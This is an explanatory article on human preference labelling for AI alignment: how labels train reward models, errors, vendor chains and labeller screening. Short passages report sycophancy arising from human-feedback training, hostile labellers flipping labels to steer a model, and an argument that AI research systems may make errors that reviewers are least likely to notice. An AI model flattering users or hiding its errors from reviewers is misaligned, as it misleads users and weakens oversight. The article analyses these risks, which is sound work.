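# Delegation and quality control in human data labelling for AI alignment

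## What alignment labels are and who produces them

Human data labelling for AI alignment means paying people to judge, rank, correct or write the outputs of AI models, so that developers, the organisations that build the models, can train them to behave as people want. The people who do this work are called labellers, and each judgement they record is a label. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy most of their labels through vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage labellers. Most labellers therefore never meet anyone who builds the models.

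Developers need these judgements because nobody can express what makes a response good as a formula that a computer could optimise. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert treats human choices as a substitute for that formula. He argues that they work as well as they do because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

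### One label, from prompt to trained model

A language model first learns from a large amount of raw text, and human labels are used only in the later stages of training, according to *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the London charity Privacy International. The standard label in those stages is the preference label, a record of which of two model responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better.

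One real example comes from Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference labels that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected for an early assistant. A user who had been asking for ideas for dates said board games were a great idea and asked whether the assistant would recommend any others. In one response, the assistant was enthusiastic about board games and offered to help invent one for the couple. In the other, it suggested different activities, such as dancing, hiking and cooking together. The labeller chose the first response.

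Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined a sample of this dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count the choice as a clear mistake. It does look like one, but Lambert describes how labellers using Anthropic's interface at the time held the conversation themselves before choosing, so whoever made this choice probably also typed the question and may have meant other board games. Even then, the winning response failed to name any. The stored label doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake, because it holds only the conversation, the two responses and which of them won.

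A preference label also leaves out how sure the labeller was. Anthropic's early interface offered an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. For training, Anthropic reduced each answer to A or B. The label also records only which of the two responses the labeller judged better, so it looks the same whether both were wrong or both were fine.

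The developer next feeds many such labels to a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which response people would prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and puts out a number, the reward. To get from rewards to choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

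$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the dancing-and-hiking response 1.5 and the board-game response 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose dancing and hiking. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

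Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. With this measure, each label pushes on the reward gap in proportion to how improbable it was under the reward model. In the example, the board-game label had a predicted probability of 0.27, so it pushes against the current ranking with a force of 0.73. A label for dancing and hiking would have pushed the other way with a force of 0.27. Labels that contradict the reward model therefore move it most, whether they are right or wrong. If many labellers judged the same pair, the pushes would balance once the predicted probability matched the share of labellers who chose each side. In that simple case the reward gap measures how far labellers agreed, which is not quite the same as how much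 better one response is.

Finally, the developer has the main model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers don't need to look at the new responses, since their earlier choices affect this step only through the reward model. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the preference labels, which saves computation but requires the same labels.

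Preference labels also become less useful as the model being trained changes. Lambert reports that they work best when both responses come from that model or a closely related one. A developer therefore has to keep collecting new labels. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages.

### Other kinds of label

A written demonstration is an answer that a labeller writes from scratch for the model to imitate. A safety rating records whether, or how badly, a single response breaks the developer's rules. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer to a particular task, such as whether a memo cites the statute that decides the case. Once an expert has written the rubric, another person or a model can do the grading.

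*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the dominant forms of feedback in fields where no automatic check can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The quality of rubrics varies a great deal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested whether rubrics could pick out which of two research reports people had preferred. General rubrics, which people had written to fit every report, did hardly better than chance, which is 50%. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question, after training on human preferences, were right about 65% of the time.

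### The chain of delegation

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the technical report released with the model) lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers, which is reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' policy clauses. According to that section, Anthropic engages these workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

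In a typical purchase, the developer and the vendor first agree on written instructions that spell out priorities and awkward cases. The vendor then finds the labellers and delivers their work in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract as lasting six weeks and worth about $500,000, and expects the developer to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Before delivery, a reviewer checks the labellers' work. The reviewer may be a labeller whom the vendor has come to trust. *Data collection for AI alignment*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions hierarchies of more and less trusted contractors as one way to assess quality.

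Each party ends up with knowledge that the others mostly lack.

| Party | Part in the work | What it knows that the others mostly do not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the specification, buys the labels, trains the model | What the labels are for, and whether the model improved |
| Vendor | Recruits, assigns and pays labellers | Who the labellers are, how they did on earlier projects, who else is buying |
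| Labeller | Judges, ranks, corrects or writes | How carefully they read, where the instructions made no sense, when they guessed |
| Reviewer | Checks finished work | Which mistakes keep coming back, and which ones there was no time to fix |

According to Privacy International, a 2023 investigation by The Verge found labellers in Kenya who worked for a platform called Remotasks without knowing that it belonged to Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Some did not know what they were training a model to do, and their projects had code names such as "Crab Generation". Labellers in that position have little to guide them when the instructions don't cover an item.

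That evidence is three years old and concerns low-paid general work. Vendors now also recruit professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. A lawyer who grades legal memos for a chatbot can presumably work out what the grades are for, but may not know which developer will use them.

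### Hidden skill and hidden effort

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent knows things the principal cannot observe, and the two do not want exactly the same things.

Before hiring, a developer cannot easily observe skill. If it needs judgements on contract law, it has no quick way to tell a good lawyer from one who is only confident. If it offers both the same rate, the good lawyer is more likely to have a better alternative, so the pool of applicants gets worse even if nobody lies. After hiring, the developer cannot easily observe effort. A labeller who reads two long responses to the end and looks up a citation submits the same single click as one who skims the opening lines. With only two responses to choose from, a labeller who picks at random will still match the careful answer half the time.

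Buyers of most goods protect themselves by inspecting what they receive. Inspecting labels is expensive because the developer has no formula for the right answer, which is also why it uses labellers. To check a label, it generally has to pay a second person for a judgement, and it cannot directly observe that person's skill or effort either.

The problem also repeats along the chain, because the vendor is both the developer's agent and the labeller's principal. Lambert describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. These failures were the vendors' own, so more careful work by individual labellers would not have prevented them.

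The textbook principal-agent problem assumes that the agent wants to do less work for the same money. A labeller who works hard to get certain labels wrong doesn't fit that assumption, so quality control needs different defences against them.

### The size of the trade in 2026

Developers do not publish how many labels they buy, so estimates have to start from spending, and most of the spending figures come from companies with a commercial interest. The consultancy Slator (2026) put the market for AI data at about $9.3 billion for the year. Slator calls this figure indicative, and it includes licensed datasets and software platforms as well as human work.

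Vendors' own figures are more specific but need some care. Mercor, which began as a recruitment start-up, raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $3 billion in "gross annualised revenue", according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. "Annualised" means that he multiplied the latest month's revenue, $250 million, by twelve. "Gross" means that the figure includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, about two-thirds of its revenue. Customers had actually paid much less. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, which drew on a financial document. It put revenue for the first half of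 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models).

Other vendors quote the same type of figure. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) reports that Garrett Lord, who runs Handshake, a job board for students that now also supplies experts to developers, claimed about $1 billion in revenue for its AI business. The company keeps around $300 million of that after paying the experts. Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report with an anonymous source, gives an annualised figure of $500 million for Micro1, a smaller competitor. The three claims add up to roughly $4.5 billion a year, though they date from different months. That sum excludes Scale AI and Surge AI, which NDTV lists at higher valuations than Mercor, so Slator's total looks plausible.

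Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Over a year that would be about $1.5 billion, close to three-quarters of the $2 billion annualised revenue that The Information reported for June, so the two figures are roughly consistent. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives some idea of the volume at one developer, though a chat may yield several labels or none.

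None of these sums covers alignment work alone. The same contracts also pay for testing finished models and for training models in subjects such as accounting or oil drilling. Some of what vendors sell involves no human judgement. Micro1, for example, sells video descriptions that software writes.

### What people still label

Models now supply much of the feedback that once came from people. A developer can ask one model to compare two responses from another, faster and more cheaply than any workforce could. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which feedback from a fairly weak model rivalled or beat human labels. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the developer needs neither a person nor a model to judge it. Lambert writes that many teams new to the field leave out human preference data altogether. The largest developers do not disclose how they divide the work,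 and he writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

People are still part of the pipeline, and Anthropic's list for Claude Opus 4.8 still includes preference selection. Beyond that, Lambert sees human work going mainly into writing prompts, which determine what a model trains on, and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Handshake's experts build such tasks by recreating the files, software and tools of a real job, setting a piece of work inside that environment, and writing the criteria for grading it.

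A mistaken line in a rubric matters more than a mistaken preference label, because it affects every attempt that a grader scores with that rubric, while the label is one comparison among many thousands. Automatic graders still depend on people. In the research-report study, human preferences remained the main signal for training the rubric writer, and a model's scores of rubric quality only supplemented them. Yeh and colleagues warn that feedback from models carries over those models' own biases and inconsistencies, which somebody then has to notice.

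Lord expects demand for experts to keep growing because each generation of models needs harder tasks than the last. His company is also developing an automatic grader so that it needs fewer experts.

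## Kinds of bad label and what each does to a model

A preference label such as the board-game one doesn't show why the labeller made that choice. The reason matters to the developer because some bad labels only weaken what a reward model learns, others teach it the opposite of what people want, and some are not mistakes.

### Telling the kinds apart

A random error is a mistake unrelated to the content of the item or to other labellers' mistakes, such as a slip of the mouse. A systematic error is a mistake that many labellers make in the same direction on the same kind of item. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. In honest disagreement, careful labellers choose different responses because they want different things from an answer,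 and nobody has made a mistake. Shirking means labelling with less care than agreed to save effort, with no wish to change the model. A deliberate error is a wrong label that someone gives to change what the model learns.

The categories overlap because "random" and "systematic" describe the pattern of mistakes, while "shirking" and "deliberate" describe why someone made them. A shirker who always clicks the response on the left produces random errors if the software shuffles which response appears on each side. Hostile labellers can choose which items to get wrong, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats the labels they flip separately from random noise.

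A labeller who always picks the longer answer may be doing so for any of three reasons, and her clicks are identical in each case. If she does it to get through the queue faster, she is shirking. If she reads both answers and mistakes length for quality, she is making an error that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls verbosity bias. The error becomes systematic once enough of her colleagues share it. If she likes detail and the instructions leave that preference open, her labels are as good as those of a colleague who likes brevity.

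This kind of disagreement can look like a high error rate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) simulated a labeller who scored responses on the same four criteria as an expert (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but weighted them differently. The two agreed on about 73% of items. A developer who treated the expert's labels as correct would record an error rate of about 27%, even though the labeller had applied his own weights perfectly.

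A label is harder to classify when the labeller faithfully follows a bad instruction. Suppose the developer asks for the response with more citations but forgets to say that the citations must be real. A conscientious labeller then picks the response with five invented citations. He has done what he was told, but the label is wrong for the developer's purpose, and everyone who follows the instruction will make the same choice. The developer has therefore caused a systematic error, which more careful labellers would only make more consistent.

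Political conviction can produce three kinds of label. Labellers on the left and right can disagree about which of two summaries of a tax debate is fairer without either being mistaken. If the question is which summary is accurate, and a labeller disbelieves a correct figure because of her politics, she has made an error, and it is systematic if her colleagues share her politics. If she knows the figure is correct but rejects the summary that contains it to push the model towards her views, the error is deliberate, even if she thinks the cause is good.

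Asking labellers for their reasons helps less than one might expect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for a justification presented the rejected response as the chosen one. In 91% of these cases, participants did not object in their written justification, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

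### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a share p of labellers would prefer response A if nobody slipped, and each label has a probability e of being flipped, whatever the item. A label for A can enter the dataset in two ways. Either the labeller prefers A and the label survives, or the labeller prefers B and the label flips. Adding the two gives the recorded share:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

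Suppose a share p = 0.9 of correct labels favour response A, and a fraction e = 0.2 of all labels are flipped at random. The recorded share favouring A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward gap as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so replacing 0.9 with 0.74 reduces the gap from about 2.2 to about 1.05, and A still receives the higher reward. Flips multiply the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so they cannot reverse a preference as long as e is below one half.

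The developer can recover some of the lost precision by collecting more labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, the measured lead of one response over another shrinks to 60% of its true size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a close pair needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to show the lead as clearly as it would without flips.

More labels do not restore the size of the gap, though. With e = 0.2, no recorded share can exceed 80%, so no fitted gap can exceed about 1.39. If 999 people in 1,000 would reject a response because it is dangerous, the true gap is 6.9, but the flipped labels give 1.38. That is hardly more than the 1.05 they give for a pair on which one person in ten disagrees. Random errors therefore do the most damage to the reward model's ability to tell a slightly worse response from a disastrous one.

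### Systematic errors can reverse the order

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the flip rate vary by item. With that change, the reassuring result no longer holds. Suppose a confident tone misleads labellers on medical questions so often that the flip rate e is 0.7. A true preference of 0.9 is then recorded as 0.34, and the reward gap becomes −0.66, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

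Collecting more labels makes this worse, because it brings the average closer to the share the process produces, and on such a pair that share favours the worse answer. With five labels, the better answer still wins the majority about 22% of the time, by luck. With 101 labels, it wins less than one time in a thousand. In the random case, where the recorded share is 0.74, the same increase raises the better answer's chance of winning from about 89% to near certainty.

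Developers often collect only one label per pair, so most of the averaging happens across pairs. The reward model learns which features winning responses have in common. Accidental clicks follow no pattern, so their effects largely cancel. But if many labellers favour length, the model learns that preference and applies it to responses that no labeller saw.

The error need not affect most labels, either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which labellers under psychological strain favour responses that comfort the user. If a fraction f of labels come from strained labellers, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, that response's share of the labels rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, its share in an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of about 0.12. A pair that should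 have gone 49 to 51 against the comforting response now goes 52 to 48 in its favour.

Training the main model can then enlarge the shift. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving far from its starting point, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal case, an extra reward gap Δr multiplies the odds of one response over the other by e^(Δr/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting response by about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the strain effect as a hypothesis and have not measured it in real preference labels. The same arithmetic applies to any shared bias, and some others have better evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that models can tend to agree more with users after training on human feedback, perhaps because people prefer responses that affirm their views.

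An audit may not catch such errors, because the person who re-judges the labels can share the bias. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that an AI system that does research, if trained on systematically flawed judgements, will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. They support this with cases and general reasoning, without an experiment that isolates the effect, but it follows fairly directly when the labellers and reviewers are the same sort of people.

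### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers can test the arithmetic by flipping a known share of preference labels and training a model on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used a smaller language model, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to write pairs of responses for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation. They labelled the pairs from the scores, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the small model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response beat the response from the model before this training.

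When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training on labels that were 45% wrong still gave a win rate above one half, and training did harm only at 50%. The formula may explain why the drop steepens. Raising the share of flipped labels from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Xu and colleagues quote the 30-point loss without saying that it applies only at high noise levels.

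Gao and colleagues tested three types of label noise and found that they did similar harm when the noise rate was the same. One type flipped labels uniformly, and the other two flipped close pairs more often than clear ones. In all three, the better response was still more likely to win each comparison than lose it. Their finding that the rate matters more than the type therefore doesn't extend to systematic errors that reverse the labels for a whole class of items.

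In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic-HH, after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. In two further runs, he swapped either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. For the smaller model, the close-pair swap changed the preferred response on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear-pair swap and 20% for swapping 30% of pairs at random.

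Accuracy, the usual test, also missed much of the effect of Wu's random swaps. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the response it scored higher changed in 11% of them. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. If the flip formula held exactly, a pair with a true preference between 50% and 90% would lose half its gap at a flip rate between 19% and 25%, so the smaller model's gap halved sooner than predicted and the larger model's later. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had earlier called four preference datasets "extremely noise invariant" and gave the same explanation, that flips made reward models less certain without reversing their predictions.

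Random errors also made the smaller model's rewards depend more on response length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on 50% swapped labels picked no better than chance according to the unaltered reward model, but its own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

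Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on content. A simulated error process looked at features such as the length of the responses and flipped the pairs on which it scored highest. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters with ordinary DPO and got the following percentages:

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
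| 0% | 68 | 67 | 99 | 87 |
| 10% | 62 | 60 | 94 | 34 |
| 20% | 59 | 56 | 84 | 30 |
| 30% | 55 | 65 | 73 | 21 |
| 40% | 52 | 64 | 59 | 27 |

Accuracy here means how often the model ranked an unaltered test pair correctly. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 53 points on HH_Golden, a dataset whose winning and losing responses are easy to tell apart. In Gao and colleagues' study, the drop at that rate was less than ten points. The studies differ in models, data and judges, so the contrast is only suggestive, and the UltraFeedback win rate recovers at high noise for no obvious reason. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if patterned errors did more damage than scattered ones.

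Xu and colleagues also tested a correction that estimates each item's flip rate during training. On HH_Golden, it kept accuracy near 99% even with 40% of labels flipped. But the simulated flips depended on features available to the correction, such as response length. If labellers all misunderstand a point of law, their errors may be unrelated to such features.

Most 2026 experiments again use random flips. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found ordinary DPO highly sensitive to the flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026) used flip rates from 5% to 30% on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each paper proposes its own correction and reports that it beat the alternatives at every rate, but these results provide little evidence about errors with a pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, and its reward model's average benchmark score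 fell from 0.84 to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 as the random share rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. Because a random choice between two responses is right half the time, 50% random labels amount to a flip rate of about 25%.

Two studies of wrong answer keys in reasoning tasks reached different results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, a deliberately systematic error. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong, while Llama models learned the wrong answers and generalised worse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance worsened by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong answers grew. How much bad feedback a model can tolerate evidently depends on what it learned before, so a tolerance measured on one small model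 is a poor guide for another.

All these experiments start from labels that somebody has declared clean, but real labels are noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are noisy, against under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled set. It also acknowledges that "noise" is ambiguous where judgements are subjective, so some of that 39% is presumably honest disagreement.

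### Whether disagreement should be kept

For the items in their Anthropic-HH sample on which people disagreed most, Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of the unreliability to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria, and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. Everything else, including outright mistakes, accounted for about 6%. The sample came from one early dataset, so these shares may not carry over to expert work.

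If most disagreement has reasons behind it, discarding it loses information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier research in which models that preserved individual labellers' perspectives outperformed majority voting on subjective tasks. In *The Judgment Paradox*, Phan (2026) proposes that developers store every expert's judgement with its reasons. If three psychiatrists prefer one response for its accuracy and two prefer the other for its safety, a model could learn that the question is contested and why. Phan also argues that experts who know a vote will discard their reasoning have an incentive to put in as little effort as they can. Phan has not tested the proposal and accepts that nobody knows how much disagreement between experts is structured and how much is noise.

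The usual reply is that training needs one decision per item. A reward model gives each response a single number, DPO needs a winner and a loser, and a user who asks a question gets one answer. Phan accepts that some training methods require the judgements to be combined, but would keep the individual judgements so that other methods can use them later. He seems clearly right to keep them, since storage is cheaper than expert time.

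However, keeping the votes is not enough to separate disagreement from error. If everyone prefers A but 40% of labels flip at random, the votes split 60–40. They split the same way if nobody makes a mistake and 40% of people prefer B. The developer should correct the errors in the first case and preserve the disagreement in the second, but it needs more information to distinguish them, such as the labellers' reasons or a second answer from each labeller.

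A reward model trained on all the votes also fails to preserve the split in what users see. A 60–40 preference gives a reward gap of 0.41. With the penalty of 0.1 used earlier, training makes A nearly 58 times as likely relative to B as it was before, so the minority's answer almost disappears. Phan therefore prefers written demonstrations for contested questions, in which the model imitates an answer that sets out the competing views. This works for a psychiatric assessment, but less well when labellers disagree about whether the model should help with a request at all, because the developer then has to decide whose judgement counts.

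## Choosing, training and instructing labellers

Before labellers start paid work, a developer can screen them for skill, teach them the task and write clearer instructions. These steps mainly reduce honest mistakes. They do little to ensure effort, because someone who reads carefully during a test can skim once hired. Developers therefore also check labels as they arrive.

### Looking for skill

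A degree, licence or job title is the easiest evidence of skill to collect. It shows that someone once passed an exam or held a post, but labelling is usually a different task from the job. A tax lawyer may know the law thoroughly and still fail to notice that a confident, well-organised answer cites the wrong case.

A qualification test gives applicants a sample of the work. They judge items for which the developer has already settled the answers, and those who match often enough pass. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, names agreement with other labellers and agreement with experts as the two standard measures. Agreement with other labellers is the weaker measure, because applicants who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can agree with one another and still be wrong.

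Short tests also misjudge many individuals. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, describes a 31-question test that applicants passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26 questions. Suppose the questions are equally hard and independent of one another. An applicant who would agree with the team on 70% of all items then passes only 2% of the time, so the test is good at removing poor applicants. It is much worse at telling good applicants from fair ones. An applicant who would agree on 90% of items passes about 81% of the time, and one who would agree on 80% passes 23% of the time. If these two groups are equally numerous, more than a fifth of those who pass from them come from the weaker group.

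The developer's own answers may also be debatable. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project that evaluates Russian-language models, when a trainee's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor in the relevant field read the trainee's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This takes expert time, but it can distinguish a misreading from a defensible opinion.

Trial work uses real items under ordinary conditions. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), new workers had an hour's phone call and ten guided examples, then did 20 tasks each. The researchers checked every task by hand and dropped two people. A trial like this shows whether someone can follow the instructions, but not how they work once they think nobody is looking. It can also miss rare mistakes, since a worker who gets one item in 20 wrong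 has a 36% chance of making no mistake in 20 tasks.

Some vendors, including Mercor, use an AI interviewer to ask applicants about their experience and field. This lets them put similar questions to thousands of people at little cost. But an interview measures how well someone can explain a subject when asked, while a labeller has to read two long answers and notice what is wrong with them. An applicant may also get answers from another model off screen. If a model scores the interview, it may reward fluency, which is one of the biases that good labellers are supposed to resist. None of the four large projects described next reports using such interviews, so their results don't show whether interview scores predict good labels.

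### What developers did from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's first attempt to train language models on human preferences went wrong partly because the labellers and the researchers wanted different things. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes experiments in which labellers picked the best of four samples. When the samples were summaries, two labellers picked the same one 46% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher did so only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The labellers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. The trained model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

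In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to align labellers' judgements with their own by working closely with them. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. It then paid them by the hour, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call.

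On one subset of the data, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the margins of error are too wide to show a real difference. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. That is roughly as high as it could be, since labellers are unlikely to agree with researchers much more often than researchers agree with each other.

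One result from the same project counts against very strict selection. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from workers with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve, and filtering the data generally made the model less accurate. Random errors would explain this, because a weak labeller's answers still contain some signal and discarding them leaves fewer labels. But these workers had already passed the training, so the result doesn't show that the training was unnecessary.

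For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a screening with four parts:

- Applicants flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several model outputs, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
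- They wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but treated these as soft limits and made the final choice by judgement.

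OpenAI then hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The figures don't support the idea that screening made the labels more consistent. They don't establish that screening did harm either, because the groups consisted of different people and may have labelled different items, and because OpenAI had screened largely for alertness to sensitive content.

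The unscreened labellers also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. In a related test, OpenAI split its training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared. Because the screened and unscreened labellers came through the same vendors, neither test could reveal a bias common to everyone those vendors supplied.

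Anthropic did much less vetting for its early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. So they spot-checked the writing of their most productive workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and never selected anyone by how well they chose between answers. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative.

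Meta used formal tests to choose labellers for Llama 2. Besides the 31 questions, applicants took a timed test of grammar, reading and writing. Another test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. They also wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded the responses by hand. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons from its labellers and found that the choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting model.

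### Close contact and light contact

Anthropic differed from OpenAI mainly in how little its researchers taught workers about what to prefer. When Anthropic was choosing which workers to vet, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data, so its effective workforce may have been smaller than OpenAI's. It also invited the workers it selected to a shared chat channel, so they were not simply an anonymous crowd.

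Labellers agreed with researchers about ten percentage points more often in OpenAI's summary project than in Anthropic's conversation project. Some of that difference surely comes from the task, because it is easier to judge a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) against one Reddit post than to judge an open conversation on any topic. The InstructGPT labellers had equally varied prompts and still agreed with one another nearly 73% of the time, which is weak evidence that contact between researchers and labellers helps.

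Light contact with workers was enough for Anthropic's largest reward model to agree with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although the model had learned from those workers' choices. Training on many labels had presumably averaged out some of their random errors.

Averaging could not remove the errors that workers shared. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with broken links. A researcher who regularly asks labellers why they chose a response might notice a habit like that. On this evidence, close contact with labellers is worthwhile mainly where the developer expects systematic errors.

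### What developers disclose now

Developers have not published anything comparable for their latest models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The popular example he gives of labelling instructions is still the document OpenAI released for InstructGPT in 2022. System cards such as Anthropic's name the kinds of work crowd workers do but do not list tests or pass marks.

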